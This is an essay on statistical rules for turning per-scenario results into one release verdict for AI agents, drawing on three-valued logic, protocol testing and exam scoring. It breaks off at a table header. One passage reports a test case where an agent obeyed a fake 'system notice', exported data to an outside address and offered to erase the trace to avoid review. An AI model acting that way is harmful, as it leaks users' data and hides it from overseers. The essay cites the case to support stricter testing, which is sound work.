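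The rule guarantees a verdict on empty work, but that verdict can be wrong. In one check on a set of accounts, Bhardwaj and colleagues required debits to equal credits and every transaction to have a category. An agent could pass by deleting all the transactions, so they also required the original transactions to be present. The shop has the same problem if it checks only that "every log entry matches a payment", because an empty log passes. The check must first require an entry for the order in question.

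The rule can also attribute a fault in the test to the agent. In one case, a missing software setting stopped the agent program from doing anything, and it returned empty output. The system reported that the agent had used all four of its attempts without success, although it had not really made any. A test therefore needs separate evidence that the agent ran.

It makes sense for the shop to combine these policies. It can rerun the test when its own servers or files were at fault, and count a failure when the agent didn't produce something it was responsible for. If the shop can't find the cause, it should keep the run in the total as unresolved.

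### What lost runs do to the pass rate

Suppose the refund scenario produces 170 successes, 10 failures and 20 runs with no result. If the shop drops the lost runs, the pass rate is 170 out of 180, or 94%. The rate over all 200 runs would have been 85% if the lost runs had all failed and 95% if they had all succeeded. In general, with s successes and u lost runs among n planned runs, the rate over all n runs would have been between s/n and (s + u)/n. These bounds differ by the share of lost runs, here ten percentage points.

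The verdict depends on how the shop counts the lost runs. If it excludes them, the scenario has 170 successes in 180 runs, with a Wilson interval of 0.901 to 0.970, and passes comfortably. If it counts them as failures, the scenario has 170 successes in 200 runs and is inconclusive. A 200-run scenario needs 180 successes to pass, so the shop cannot be sure of a pass until replacement runs add ten more successes.

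A comparison with the previous version, which succeeded on 192 of 200 runs, has the same problem. If the shop drops the lost runs, the new version looks only 1.6 points worse. If it includes them, the drop is somewhere between 1 and 11 points, which may or may not reach the five points that matter to the shop.

The 94% is a fair estimate only if the losses are unrelated to how the runs would have ended. That is probably true of a power cut, but not of an agent that gets stuck until the time limit. If all 20 losses happened that way, the correct figure is 85%.

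Rerunning does not always remove the bias. Suppose successful refund conversations take 5 minutes, unsuccessful ones take 15, and the test server has a 5% chance of crashing in each minute. Crashes then remove a larger share of failures than of successes. An agent with a true pass rate of 85% would lose about 27% of its runs and show a pass rate of 90% on the rest. Restarting the interrupted runs from the beginning leaves the same bias, because the new runs also count only if they finish. Resuming each run from where it stopped avoids the problem.

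*Accelerate Bench* had 768 scored runs and another 349 that ended without a usable score because of interruptions, errors or evaluator faults. It used both resumed and fresh runs to fill the gaps, and never chose which finished runs to count based on their scores. That rule prevents a tester from picking favourable results, but it does not correct for long runs breaking more often. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends counting infrastructure errors even when they are not held against the agent, arguing that a set of runs that keeps losing members is no longer the sample the tester meant to take.

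The bounds are close together when few runs are missing. In the additional experiments of *From Evidence to Action*, 2,062 of 2,073 planned runs had a score, so the bounds on the overall success rate are about half a percentage point apart. Only 53 of 6,000 runs are missing from the data of Barres and colleagues, but they have more effect on a measure that needs three scored runs per task. The best agent had three scored runs on 94 of the 100 tasks and succeeded every time on 47 of them, which gives the published figure of 50.0%. Over all 100 tasks, the figure could be from 47% to 53%.

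## Fail first, then inconclusive, then pass: the rule and its logic

Once every scenario has a verdict, combining the verdicts requires no further statistics. Under the worst-verdict rule, which Bhardwaj states as Definition 3.11, the suite fails if any scenario fails, is inconclusive if none fails but at least one is inconclusive, and passes if every scenario passes.

Suppose the online shop's support agent passes 18 of its 20 scenarios, fails the refund scenario and gets an inconclusive result on the late-delivery scenario. The suite fails. If the agent had passed the refund scenario, the suite would be inconclusive.

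The rule amounts to taking a minimum. Write fail as 0, inconclusive as ½ and pass as 1, and let V(Sⱼ) be the verdict on scenario j. Then

suite verdict = min[ V(S₁), V(S₂), …, V(Sₘ) ]

The minimum is 0 if any scenario has a 0, ½ if there is no 0 but at least one ½, and 1 if every scenario has a 1. These are the three cases of the definition. Only the order of the numbers, from worst to best, matters, so 0, 1 and 2 would give the same verdicts. The value ½ does not mean that an inconclusive scenario is half a pass.

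Logicians know this operation as conjunction, or "and", in the strong three-valued logic that Stephen Kleene introduced in 1938. In ordinary logic, "A and B" is true only if both parts are true, so with 0 for false and 1 for true its value is the lower of the two. Marcos, Přenosil and Egré, in *Many-Valued Logic*, present Kleene's version as the same definition with ½ added to the list of values. For two scenarios it gives this table:

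| | Fail | Inconclusive | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fail** | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| **Inconclusive** | Fail | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| **Pass** | Fail | Inconclusive | Pass |

For a longer suite, the tester combines the first two verdicts, then combines the result with the third, and so on.

Smith (2010), in *Many-Valued Logics*, describes two ways to read such a table. One is to take the lowest value, as above. The other is to treat the third value as a true or false that nobody knows yet, and to try both. If both give the same answer, that answer goes in the table, and otherwise the entry is "unknown". Applied to test suites, this second reading explains why an inconclusive scenario only sometimes affects the verdict.

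### When an inconclusive scenario can change the answer

A suite verdict is decisive if it is pass or fail. *Settling* a suite means replacing each inconclusive verdict with either pass or fail and leaving the other verdicts unchanged. A suite with u inconclusive scenarios can be settled in 2ᵘ ways. A settled suite passes if all its scenarios pass and fails otherwise.

The worst-verdict rule is decisive exactly when every way of settling the suite gives the same answer, and it then gives that answer. The proof takes three cases, which together cover every suite:

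- **At least one scenario fails.** Settling leaves that failure in place, so the suite fails however the inconclusive scenarios turn out. The rule says fail.
- **Every scenario passes.** There is nothing to settle, and the suite passes. The rule says pass.
- **No scenario fails and at least one is inconclusive.** Settling them all as passes makes the suite pass, and settling any of them as a fail makes it fail. The answers differ, and the rule says inconclusive.

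In the shop's suite, the refund scenario has already failed, so another thousand runs of the late-delivery scenario could not change the verdict. If the refund scenario had passed, the verdict would depend on the result of the late-delivery scenario.

No other rule has this property, since the property fixes the verdict in every case. But the proof assumes that a settled suite with one failure should fail, which is a separate and contested question. A team that accepts 18 passes out of 20 could use the same reasoning to get a different rule, under which the suite passes once 18 scenarios have passed, fails once three have failed, and is otherwise inconclusive. With 17 passes, one fail and two inconclusive scenarios, the suite could end with 17 to 19 passes, so the verdict would be inconclusive. The logic justifies how the rule treats inconclusive results, whatever standard the team sets for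 a settled suite.

The property also concerns only which verdicts are possible, regardless of how likely they are. If three scenarios are inconclusive and the other 17 pass, only one of the eight ways to settle the three makes the suite pass. That does not make a pass unlikely, since the agent may have succeeded on 179 of 200 runs in each of the three, one success short of a pass.

Another limit is that the rule treats each inconclusive scenario as if it could pass or fail regardless of the others. Smith gives an example from Kleene's logic, where "p and not p" is unknown when p is unknown, although it is false whether p is true or false. Similarly, suppose one scenario in a suite requires the agent to ask for confirmation in at least 85% of runs on a certain order, and another, written by a different team, requires it to complete the same order without asking in at least 85% of runs. No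 agent can meet both requirements. If the test server crashes and both scenarios are inconclusive, the suite is inconclusive too, even though it can never pass. The remedy is to find the contradiction and fix the scenarios.

### Getting three verdicts from a pass-or-fail tool

Many automated testing tools accept only pass or fail. Arora and Rao (2017) faced a similar restriction in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Incomplete Models*. They wanted to check statements about a system without knowing whether some of its parts were correct. The existing checking program, PRISM, returned only true or false, so they called it twice.

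A test suite passes if it would pass even with every inconclusive scenario counted as failed. Otherwise, it fails if it would fail even with every inconclusive scenario counted as passed. If neither condition holds, the verdict is inconclusive.

Two checks are enough because changing a scenario from fail to pass can never make a passing suite fail. Counting the inconclusive scenarios as failed gives the worst case, counting them as passed gives the best case, and every other combination falls between the two. With ten inconclusive scenarios, this avoids checking all 1,024 combinations. Arora and Rao need an extra step for statements containing "not", because making one part true can make the whole statement false. The worst-verdict rule contains no "not", so a suite doesn't need that step.

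The same method works within a scenario, for runs that the tester has lost. The refund scenario is missing 20 runs. Its result would be inconclusive in the worst case and a pass in the best case, so the scenario is inconclusive until the shop replaces those runs.

### What the rule allows and forbids

Because the suite verdict is a minimum, neither the order nor the grouping of the scenarios affects it. The shop could give its refund, delivery and account scenarios a verdict each, then combine those three verdicts, and get the same result as combining all 20 scenarios at once. Grouping can change the result of a majority vote. For example, nine scenarios might fall into three groups, two with one pass and two fails each and the third with three passes. A vote over all nine gives a pass by five to four, but a vote within each group followed by a vote among the groups gives a fail by two to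 one.

Counting the same scenario verdict twice doesn't change the result either, since the lower of two equal verdicts is the same verdict. But if the shop tests the refund scenario with another 200 runs, the second verdict can differ from the first, and the suite takes the worse of the two. An agent with a true pass rate of 0.90 passes one 200-run test 56% of the time, but passes two in a row only about 31% of the time.

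A tester who only needs the suite verdict can stop at the first fail. If the third scenario fails, the shop has used 600 runs and can skip the other 3,400. It can save more runs by starting with the scenarios most likely to fail, since the order doesn't affect the verdict. An inconclusive or pass verdict takes all 4,000 runs, because any remaining scenario could still fail.

The same asymmetry appears in software verification, where one program is used to try to prove that another can never break a given rule. *Parallel Program Analysis on Path Ranges* (Haltermann, Jakobs and colleagues, 2024) divides the possible paths through a program among several analyses that run in parallel. When one analysis finds a violation, the system reports it and aborts the others. The program is proved correct only if every analysis succeeds on its own part. In one of the paper's examples, an analysis that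 reasons about whole classes of values quickly proves its part safe. The other has to check 2,147,483,647 values one at a time and will probably run out of time, which would leave the program as a whole unproved. The paper reduces this problem by letting an analysis that has finished take over the parts still open.

Stopping early has drawbacks in both fields. Haltermann and colleagues note that a second violation can be useful to developers because it may be shorter or simpler than the first. The shop would learn about only one broken scenario per test, fix it, and perhaps find the next one a day later. Stopping early is also riskier for the shop than for the program verifier. A violation in a program comes with a path that a developer can follow to the error, whereas a failed scenario is a statistical judgement on 200 runs and can be a false failure. A tester who stops there bases the whole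 suite's verdict on that one judgement.

Adding a scenario can never improve the suite verdict, but removing one can. With 19 passes and one fail, the shop could turn a failed suite into a passed one by deleting the refund scenario, or by marking it "skipped" and leaving it out of the count. Removing a scenario is sometimes justified, for example if its evaluator is faulty. But the shop should decide the list of scenarios before testing and report any later removal, because otherwise two suite verdicts may be based on different tests.

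All this assumes that a scenario's verdict does not depend on what else is in the suite. That assumption does not hold under the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which Bhardwaj recommends to limit false failures, because it makes the cut-off for p-values stricter as the suite grows. In a comparison of two versions over 20 scenarios, the smallest p-value must be no higher than 0.05 ÷ 20 = 0.0025 to count as significant. The refund scenario's drop from 192 to 180 successes had a p-value of about 0.01, so it fails when tested alone. In a suite of 20, with only 200 runs per version, it becomes inconclusive. Adding 19 scenarios can therefore improve the suite verdict from fail to inconclusive without any change in the refund results. A tester using this correction also has to fix the number of scenarios in advance and cannot treat a duplicate as harmless, because it makes the suite longer.

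### A suite with nothing in it

Definition 3.11 sets no minimum number of scenarios. A suite with none passes, because it contains no scenario that could make "every scenario passes" false.

This can happen by accident. Suppose the shop's release script runs every scenario labeled "support", and someone renames the label to "customer-support". The script finds no scenarios, so nothing fails, and a literal implementation of the rule reports a pass.

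Ericsson (2018), in training material for telecommunications testers, calls a suite *sound* if every system that does not pass it is faulty, and *exhaustive* if every system that passes is correct. An empty suite is sound but useless as a test, because it never rejects any agent, good or bad.

The simplest fix is to define an empty suite as inconclusive, but that would not catch a script that finds only 12 of the 20 scenarios. It is safer to keep a separate list of the scenarios the suite should contain and record any scenario without a result as inconclusive. The renamed label would then produce 20 inconclusive scenarios and an inconclusive suite, and a script that found only 12 could not produce a pass. A release gate can separately require minimum coverage, since the 20 scenarios may not cover enough of the agent's work.

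### The older rule in protocol testing

Telecommunications engineers ranked verdicts this way in their test language, TTCN-3, long before anyone tested AI agents. The International Telecommunication Union's edition of the standard (ITU, 2003) already had a clause headed "Verdict values and overwriting rules". *The Testing and Test Control Notation version 3* (ETSI, 2021), a later edition from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, sets out the rules in full.

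A TTCN-3 test can have several components, which run in parallel and exchange messages with the system being tested. Each component keeps its own verdict, which starts as "none" and can change many times during the test, but only for the worse. If a component sets its verdict to pass after a correct reply, then to fail after a forbidden message, the verdict stays at fail even if another correct reply leads the component to set pass again. When a component finishes, the test system combines its verdict with that of the whole test under the same rules.

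Eclipse Titan's *setverdict*, a help page for an open-source TTCN-3 tool, summarizes this as a ban on any later verdict that would "improve" an earlier one. The tool's source code lists the verdicts, from mildest to most severe, as none, pass, inconc, fail and error. Without none and error, this is Bhardwaj's order.

In TTCN-3, however, the rule combines what several components observed during one execution of one test, which for an AI agent would be a single run. A control program runs the tests one after another and can use each verdict to choose what to do next, such as running a recovery test after anything other than a pass. ETSI leaves any further use of the verdicts to whoever writes the control program. One forbidden message is enough to show that a system breaks its specification, so it makes sense that nothing afterwards can undo the fail. Bhardwaj applies the same order to verdicts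 that each summarise many runs and can be wrong by chance.

The starting value "none" avoids part of the empty-suite problem, because a TTCN-3 test in which no component sets a verdict ends with "none" rather than a pass. But a pass overrides "none", so if two components pass and a third never sets a verdict, the test passes. If a shop followed this convention and recorded an unrun scenario as "none", the suite would still pass when the other 19 scenarios passed. "Inconclusive" is the right entry for a required scenario that never ran.

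"Error" is at the other end of the order. Only the test system can set it, to show that the test itself went wrong, and no other verdict can replace it. An error also replaces a fail that a component has already recorded.

### A failure next to an unresolved result

A failed scenario and an unresolved one can be combined in several ways. In Kleene's strong logic, the combined result is a fail. In Kleene's weak logic, also named after the logician Dmitry Bochvar, the result is unknown if any part is unknown. TTCN-3 distinguishes two kinds of unresolved result, one less severe than a fail and one more severe.

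| Results to combine | Strong Kleene (Bhardwaj) | Weak Kleene | TTCN-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass and inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Fail and inconclusive | Fail | Inconclusive | Fail |
| Fail and tester error | Fail, if the error counts as inconclusive | Inconclusive, if the error counts as inconclusive | Error |
| Order from worst to best | Fail, inconclusive, pass | Inconclusive, fail, pass | Error, fail, inconclusive, pass |

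As the last row shows, each rule takes the worst verdict, and the rules differ only in how they rank the verdicts. The order, grouping and duplication of results therefore make no difference, and adding a result can never improve the verdict by that rule's ranking. But only the first rule lets a tester stop at the first fail, because under the other two a later result can still overturn it.

A fail should override an inconclusive result when the inconclusive result doesn't affect the evidence for the failure. Suppose the support agent succeeds on 150 of 200 refund runs, which is a fail, and on 170 of 200 late-delivery runs, which is inconclusive. Whatever the shop learns about late deliveries, the agent still fails on refunds, so the combined verdict is a fail.

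The weak rule would call this suite inconclusive. It would do the same if 19 scenarios failed and one was inconclusive, which makes it a poor general rule for release testing. An agent could also avoid a failed suite by leaving too little evidence in a single scenario. The weak rule suits calculations that need every value, such as the average pass rate over all 20 scenarios.

It also suits a fault that affects the whole suite. Suppose the late-delivery scenario is unresolved because the shop finds last year's orders in the test database, which all 20 scenarios use. The agent may have failed the refund scenario because it correctly refused refunds on year-old orders. The passes are also suspect because they relied on the same data. The shop should discard all 20 verdicts, repair the database and start again.

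A separate error verdict lets the tester distinguish these situations. The shop could reserve "error" for faults in components that all the scenarios share, such as the database, the evaluator or the model version, and let it outrank a fail. A fault that affects one scenario, such as a server crash during the late-delivery runs, would make only that scenario inconclusive. In TTCN-3, an error affects only the test in which it occurs, because the standard does not combine the tests into one verdict. If the shop counted every local crash as an error for the whole suite, one crash could override 19 sound verdicts.

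TTCN-3's timeout convention would be a mistake for AI agents. ETSI requires the verdict "error" when a test exceeds the time limit set by the control program. An agent stuck in a loop would then produce an error instead of a failure, and the error would outrank any failure the test had already found.

An error verdict that outranks a fail also makes early stopping less safe. The shop can deal with this by checking the database, the evaluator and the model version before the first scenario, and again before it reports a fail.

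Some failures still count even when a fault affects every test. If the records show that the agent changed another customer's account, that test fails even though the orders in the database were a year old. The shop can discard the other 19 verdicts, but the suite still fails because of that one.

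## Whether one failed scenario should decide

Under the worst-verdict rule, 19 passes cannot outweigh a single fail. The argument for such a strict rule has four premises:

1. A suite pass means that every scenario meets its requirement.
2. Each scenario describes something the agent must do.
3. A fail verdict is reliable evidence that the agent does not do it.
4. Success in other scenarios cannot make up for the failure.

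If premises 1 and 3 hold, calling a suite with a failed scenario a pass is inaccurate. Premises 2 and 4 explain why the label matters. A team that rejected premises 2 and 4 could agree that the suite had failed but still release the agent because its average was good.

Suppose the online shop's support agent can delete customer records, and one of the 20 scenarios requires that it never do so without confirmation. The agent succeeds on 198 of 200 runs in each of the other 19 scenarios, but on only 120 of 200 in this one. Its average pass rate is

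(19 × 0.99 + 0.60) ÷ 20 = 0.97

which looks excellent, although the agent deleted records without asking in 80 runs. If it had done so in all 200, the average would still have been 0.94, because one scenario in 20 can lower the average by at most five percentage points. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) calls this "averaging away a non negotiable defect".

### Suites that only measure general ability

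Premise 1 is false for a benchmark that exists to compare systems. In *GameEngineBench*, La, Jo and colleagues (2026) gave 110 programming tasks to eleven AI systems, each a model paired with software that lets it edit files and run commands. Each task was to restore a missing feature in a video game project. The best system solved 51 tasks, and 43 tasks were not solved by any system. The worst-verdict rule would fail every system, so La and colleagues sensibly compare the share of tasks each one solved.

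Within a task, however, they apply the strict rule. Each task has about ten hidden tests on average, and it counts as solved only if the code compiles and passes all of them. One task asks for the round-by-round structure of a multiplayer game. Five systems passed nine of its ten tests, but their games did not work, because no system passed the test that plays a two-round match over a network. In six submissions, a player's machine could start the pause between rounds, which only the server may do.

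The tasks are a sample of programming work, so replacing one with another of similar difficulty would hardly change what the score means. The ten tests cover parts of a single feature, and none can replace another. The shop's suite resembles the ten tests if the shop chose each scenario because it matters in its own right. If the shop picked 20 typical conversations at random to estimate the quality of its service, the average is the right summary. The shop can also report both the average and the verdict, so that the average shows progress while the verdict is still a fail.

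### Scenarios of unequal gravity

Suppose another scenario requires the agent to greet customers by name. Under the worst-verdict rule, an agent that doesn't do this fails the suite, just as one that deletes records does. A lower threshold for greetings would make the scenario fail less often, but whenever it did fail, the whole suite would still fail.

The reply is that the shop has to make premise 2 true. If the shop would release the agent even if the greeting scenario failed, then greeting by name is not a requirement, and the scenario should not decide the verdict. The shop can still run it for information.

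*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) uses such a division for systems that answer questions from a company's documents. Each check has one of three settings. A failed "observe" check only appears in the report, a failed "review" check sends the case to a person, and a failed "block" check stops the release. Failing any check on a fixed critical list, which includes leaks of personal data, also stops the release, whatever the check's setting. This protects against someone setting a critical check to "observe" by mistake.

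Medical examiners make the same distinction. *Use of Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)* describes a practical exam for health workers in Nigeria who were learning to fit a contraceptive device. Trainees had to perform every critical step correctly and at least 80% of the non-critical steps. Under such a rule, each critical step has a *veto*, meaning that a candidate who fails it fails the exam. The worst-verdict rule still applies, but only to the critical steps.

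The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends a similar order of work for releasing agents. The team first sets hard limits on catastrophic events and rule violations, and a minimum for the records auditors need. It then trades off success rate, speed and cost only within those limits. This matches safety-critical engineering, where every field sets specific targets for catastrophic failures, as Rabanser and colleagues note.

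Some tools build the veto into a score. In a case from *EIO-Agents* (2026), a message contained a fake "system notice" asking an agent to export data to an outside email address. The agent reported that it had done so and offered to delete the address from its notes "to prevent any review issues". This one proven breach capped the agent's score at 49, below the 85 required for release. A cap below the required score has the same effect as a veto, but it is easier to misread because 49 looks like a measure of the agent's overall quality.

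Even if one failed scenario can veto a pass, the verdict still depends on how reliably the tests detect failures. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) requires safety rules to hold in every one of three to five runs and reports the result for each scenario separately. Separate reporting keeps a failure from being averaged away, but even with five runs, an agent that breaks a rule in one run out of ten will pass all five 59% of the time.

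### When the fail verdict is wrong

Every scenario adds another chance of a false failure, so premise 3 becomes harder to defend as a suite grows. The evaluator's reliability also matters. Zieky and Perie warn in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement* that if students must pass every part of an exam, the least reliable score controls who passes. If 19 of the shop's scenarios use coded checks and one uses a poor judge model, one error by that judge can fail the whole suite.

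Poor judges can be hard to recognise. Zeloni and colleagues asked judge models to score 1,200 answers on whether the source documents supported them. A cheap model, gpt-4.1-nano, scored a supported answer above an unsupported one only about 60% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%, but its output was always correctly formatted. Zeloni and colleagues therefore start judge-based checks in the "review" setting and let a check block a release only after the judge's scores match human labels closely enough. They recommend testing this on 100 or more labelled cases. The shop could likewise let a scenario fail the suite only after the scenario's evaluator has been tested.

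A fault in the *harness*, the software that runs the tests and calculates the results, can also produce wrong verdicts. Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, tested video models on 506 pairs of clips. The models had to tell a physically possible clip, in which a barrier stops a solid object, from an impossible one, in which the object passes through. Their method, TetraState, runs each test under four settings that change how much of the video the model uses, then labels the test by how many of the four answers were right. Two right answers count as inconclusive.

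Huo and colleagues found that their own harness for V-JEPA 2, a model made by Meta, had been averaging empty padding values into the scores. Fixing this bug raised accuracy only from 48.3% to 48.5%, but it changed the labels of 11 tests. Five tests got worse and six got better, so the changes almost cancelled out. Eight of the 11 went from right under all four settings to wrong under all four, or the reverse.

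A deliberate change to the scoring method had a much larger effect. It changed 214 of the 506 labels, 114 of them for the worse. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points to 51.1%, even though the number of tests the model got right fell from 228 to 226. This happened because accuracy excludes inconclusive tests, and the number of conclusive tests fell from 470 to 442.

The model was the same throughout, so these results count against premise 3. If a tester drew 20 of the 506 tests at random, there would be a 36% chance that the padding bug had affected at least one label. But averages are no more reliable than single results. Accuracy looked stable only because errors in opposite directions cancelled, so a team that only required accuracy not to fall would have accepted both revisions without inspecting any tests. Huo and colleagues treat a worse label as a reason to inspect the test, not as proof that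 the model is at fault. They also give every version of the harness its own identifier, so that nobody mistakes a change in the harness for a change in the model. Because they picked both revisions after the fact and used only one model, their results show that such shifts can happen but not how often.

Premise 3 is much more likely to hold in GameEngineBench, where every evaluator is a compiled test. La and colleagues regraded all 1,210 submissions on fresh machines, and only 10 of 11,307 individual test results differed. No verdict changed, so all ten must have been in submissions that also failed another test. Two experts also reviewed 195 submissions between them and upheld every verdict. A rule that every test must pass is easy to defend under these conditions, because a fail almost never depends on luck in the grading.

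The shop cannot assume this result applies to its support agent, because a submission in GameEngineBench is a fixed piece of code, whereas the agent behaves differently in every run. La and colleagues let each system attempt each task only once, so the stable verdicts do not show that a second attempt would have ended the same way.

### What exam research says about compensation

Examiners have long argued about premise 4. *Conjunctive* scoring requires a pass in every part of an exam, while *compensatory* scoring lets a strong part make up for a weak one. In an example from Zieky and Perie, the pass marks are 26 for geometry and 30 for algebra, and a student scores 20 and 36. The student fails under conjunctive scoring but passes under compensatory scoring, because the total of 56 is high enough. Zieky and Perie think compensation makes sense in many school subjects, but not in tests of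 English as a foreign language, because reading English well does not make up for being unable to speak it.

Agents also need several abilities, and strength in one cannot make up for weakness in another. *AI-GRACE* (2026) works through the plan for an AI assistant that explains bills and makes payments. The assistant could give an accurate answer that still manipulates the client, so the framework requires separate evidence of quality, safety and security.

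The main statistical argument for compensation is that an average is more reliable than its parts. *Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals* notes that teachers in healthcare often insist on a pass in every paper even though compensatory scoring tends to be more reliable. In the shop's results, too, the 95% interval for the agent's average runs from about 0.966 to 0.975, while the interval for the record-deletion scenario is far wider, from 0.53 to 0.67. But the average does not measure how well the agent handles record deletion, and even the top of that scenario's interval is far below what the shop can accept.

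Yocarini (2019), in *Testing in Higher Education*, compared the two kinds of scoring by simulating first-year university students with known abilities. The simulations used data from psychology students in Rotterdam and varied the number of courses, the reliability of the exams, the correlation between them and the number of resits. Dutch grades run from 1 to 10. In the table, a false failure is a qualified student who fails and a false pass is an unqualified student who passes, each as a share of the group concerned:

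| Rule for passing the year | False failures | False passes | All wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of at least 6 | 3% | 55% | 14% |
| Average of at least 6, no grade below 4 | 12% | 41% | 18% |
| Average of at least 6, no grade below 5 | 25% | 29% | 25% |
| At least 6 in every course | 37% | 14% | 17% |

With a stricter minimum grade, more of the qualified students fail and fewer of the unqualified students pass. Examiners cannot choose the best rule from the last column, because "qualified" means something different in each row. A student whose true ability is 8 in most courses and 4 in one is qualified under the first rule but unqualified under the last. Examiners have to decide what a pass should mean before they compare error rates.

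A 1962 result by the psychometrician Lord, summarised by Yocarini, is a bigger problem for the worst-verdict rule. Lord showed that even if students need enough ability in every subject, the best rule for the observed scores allows some compensation when those scores contain random error. A student with 5.9 in one course and 9 in a closely related one has probably had a bad day, whereas a student with 5.9 and 6.1 may well be below the standard. Good results elsewhere can therefore be evidence about the failed part, even when they cannot make up for a real failure there.

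How much this matters for an agent depends on how noisy the verdicts are and how closely the scenarios are related. An exam board usually has one or two attempts per student, while the shop has 200 runs per scenario and can add more if a result is borderline. Passing other scenarios can also be weak evidence about the failed one. In GameEngineBench, 348 submissions passed every test confined to a single machine's copy of the game, but 64 of them failed a test of another player's copy. In the record-deletion scenario, 80 violations in 200 runs are far too many to attribute to chance, however well the agent handles deliveries.

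Yocarini recommends allowing compensation only within clusters of related courses. Introductory psychology courses may be similar enough for a high grade in one to make up for a low grade in another, but specialised master's courses are not. The shop could likewise let three refund scenarios that differ only in the product make up for one another, but not let good refund results make up for deleted accounts.

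Strict rules can also reject people whom examiners consider competent. *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence* tested 13 trainee surgeons at eight stations, and only one trainee passed all eight. Requiring a pass at every station would have failed at least six of the seven senior trainees. Requiring a minimum average score passed nine trainees, including all the seniors, and adding a requirement to pass at least half the stations changed no result. The exam was meant to measure overall operative competence, so an average suited it. If every station had tested a skill that every surgeon must have, the same results would have raised concerns about the trainees.

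### Averages, quotas, vetoes and group minimums

The table applies five rules to the agent that deletes records. p̂ is a scenario's observed pass rate, m is the number of scenarios, A is the required average (0.85 in the example) and q is the required number of passes (18 of 20, or 17 of the 19 non-critical scenarios).

| Rule | The suite passes if | Result in the example | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
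| Worst verdict | all m scenarios pass | Fail | Every scenario is a separate requirement |
| Average | (p̂₁ + … + p̂ₘ) ÷ m ≥ A | Pass, at 0.97 | Comparing general ability |
| Quota | number of passes ≥ q | Pass, with 19 | Scenarios that can stand in for one another |
| Severity classes with vetoes | all critical scenarios pass, and passes among the rest ≥ q | Fail | A few intolerable failures among many tolerable ones |
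| Minimum per group | average p̂ in every group ≥ A | Depends on the groups | Several abilities, each with similar scenarios |

These are the conditions for a pass. To allow for inconclusive results, the tester can check whether the unresolved scenarios could still change a count, or calculate a confidence interval for an average.

Giving important scenarios more weight does not fix the problem with averaging. For the weighted average to fall below 0.85, the record-deletion scenario would need about 36% of the total weight. The shop could not give that much to each of three critical scenarios, since the weights would exceed 100%. A geometric mean, the m-th root of the product of the m pass rates, does little better. Bhardwaj uses one to combine measures of how thoroughly a suite tests an agent, because it penalises imbalance. In the example, it gives 0.966 instead of 0.971. It drops sharply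 only when a scenario's pass rate is close to zero.

Quotas limit how many scenarios can fail, but not which ones. They suit cases such as 20 delivery questions of similar difficulty and importance, where it hardly matters which two the agent gets wrong. A medical exam at Michigan State University combines a quota with stricter conditions within each case. According to *Documenting clinical performance problems among medical students*, a student must pass at least four of six encounters with actors who play patients, and it doesn't matter which four. To pass an encounter, the student needs minimum competence in each of communication, history-taking and physical examination, so good communication does not make up for a poor examination.

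Group minimums work only if the groups are small or their members are alike. If the shop puts record deletion in a group with four other scenarios at 0.99, the group's average is 0.91 and the suite passes. In a group of three, the average is 0.86 and the suite still passes. Record deletion fails the suite only if it is in a group of two or on its own. A group of one is a scenario with a veto. If every scenario has its own group, the suite passes only if every observed pass rate reaches its minimum.

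Severity classes are usually the best choice for a release suite that mixes serious and minor requirements. The shop can apply the worst-verdict rule to payments, personal data and record deletion, and a quota or group minimum to greetings and other matters of style. It should assign the classes before testing, because after a failure people will be strongly tempted to decide that the failed scenario was never critical.

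### The incentive to keep suites short and easy

Under the worst-verdict rule, an extra scenario can never improve the verdict, so a team that wants a pass has a reason to write few scenarios, make them easy and set low thresholds. For example, the shop's suite passes if nobody writes the record-deletion scenario.

Averaging instead encourages teams to add easy scenarios. An agent with a pass rate of 0.60 in one scenario can reach an average of 0.86 if the team adds two scenarios at 0.99. Such padding doesn't help under the worst-verdict rule, because the original scenario still fails. Padding is easier to notice than a missing scenario, though, because anyone who reads the suite can see the added scenarios.

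The standard reply is to freeze the test suite before testing, so that a team cannot quietly drop a scenario after seeing it fail. La and colleagues froze their tests, hid them from the systems and then had every system attempt all 110 tasks again. Zeloni and colleagues save a copy of the test cases and settings with every result, along with a digital fingerprint that reveals later changes.

A suite fixed beforehand can still be too easy. La and colleagues revised their tests after looking at failures by the same eleven systems, and only then froze them. Some revisions corrected tests that rejected valid solutions, but revising tests this way can also make a suite easier for the systems it will be used to judge. To check the tests, La and colleagues put one deliberate fault into each of 567 copies of correct solutions, and the tests caught 550. They had also used these faults to find and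 repair weak tests, so the tests would probably catch a smaller share of new faults. Bhardwaj proposes a similar check for agents, with faults in the instructions, tools, model or context. The shop could remove the instruction to ask for confirmation and see whether the agent then fails the suite.

Coverage figures can show that a test suite is too short. If an agent has ten tools and the tests use only three, Bhardwaj's *tool coverage* is 0.30. A low figure shows a definite gap, but a high one is weak evidence of thorough testing because the measure counts a tool as covered after one trivial use.

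*Agentic Behavior Engineering* goes further and only ever adds cases. When an agent fails in real use, experts turn the incident into a repeatable test, which stays in the suite permanently once the team has fixed the problem. The team then cannot get a pass by removing scenarios. But a growing suite costs more to run and has more chances of a false failure, and some of its scenarios will become outdated. If the shop extends its refund period from 30 to 60 days, a scenario that expects a refusal on day 45 is wrong. The shop needs a way to retire such scenarios, but someone outside the team whose agent is under test should make the decision, and the reason should be recorded before the next test begins.

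## False failures and false passes as the suite grows

Adding scenarios makes a suite more likely to fail a good agent by mistake, but no more likely to pass a bad one. Under the worst-verdict rule, one wrong fail verdict fails the whole suite. A bad agent passes only if every *deficient* scenario, meaning one on which its true pass rate is below the threshold, passes by mistake.

### One wrong verdict fails the suite

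Suppose every scenario meets its requirement, so that any suite failure is false. Let a be the chance that one such scenario gets a fail verdict anyway. If the results are independent, all m scenarios avoid this with probability (1 − a)ᵐ, so

chance of a false suite failure = 1 − (1 − a)ᵐ

A 95% confidence interval leaves a nominal 2.5% on each side. A scenario whose true pass rate is exactly at the threshold therefore has a nominal 2.5% chance of a false failure. If all the scenarios are in this position, the chances grow as follows:

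| Scenarios in the suite | False suite failure | False suite pass, at most |
|---|---|---|
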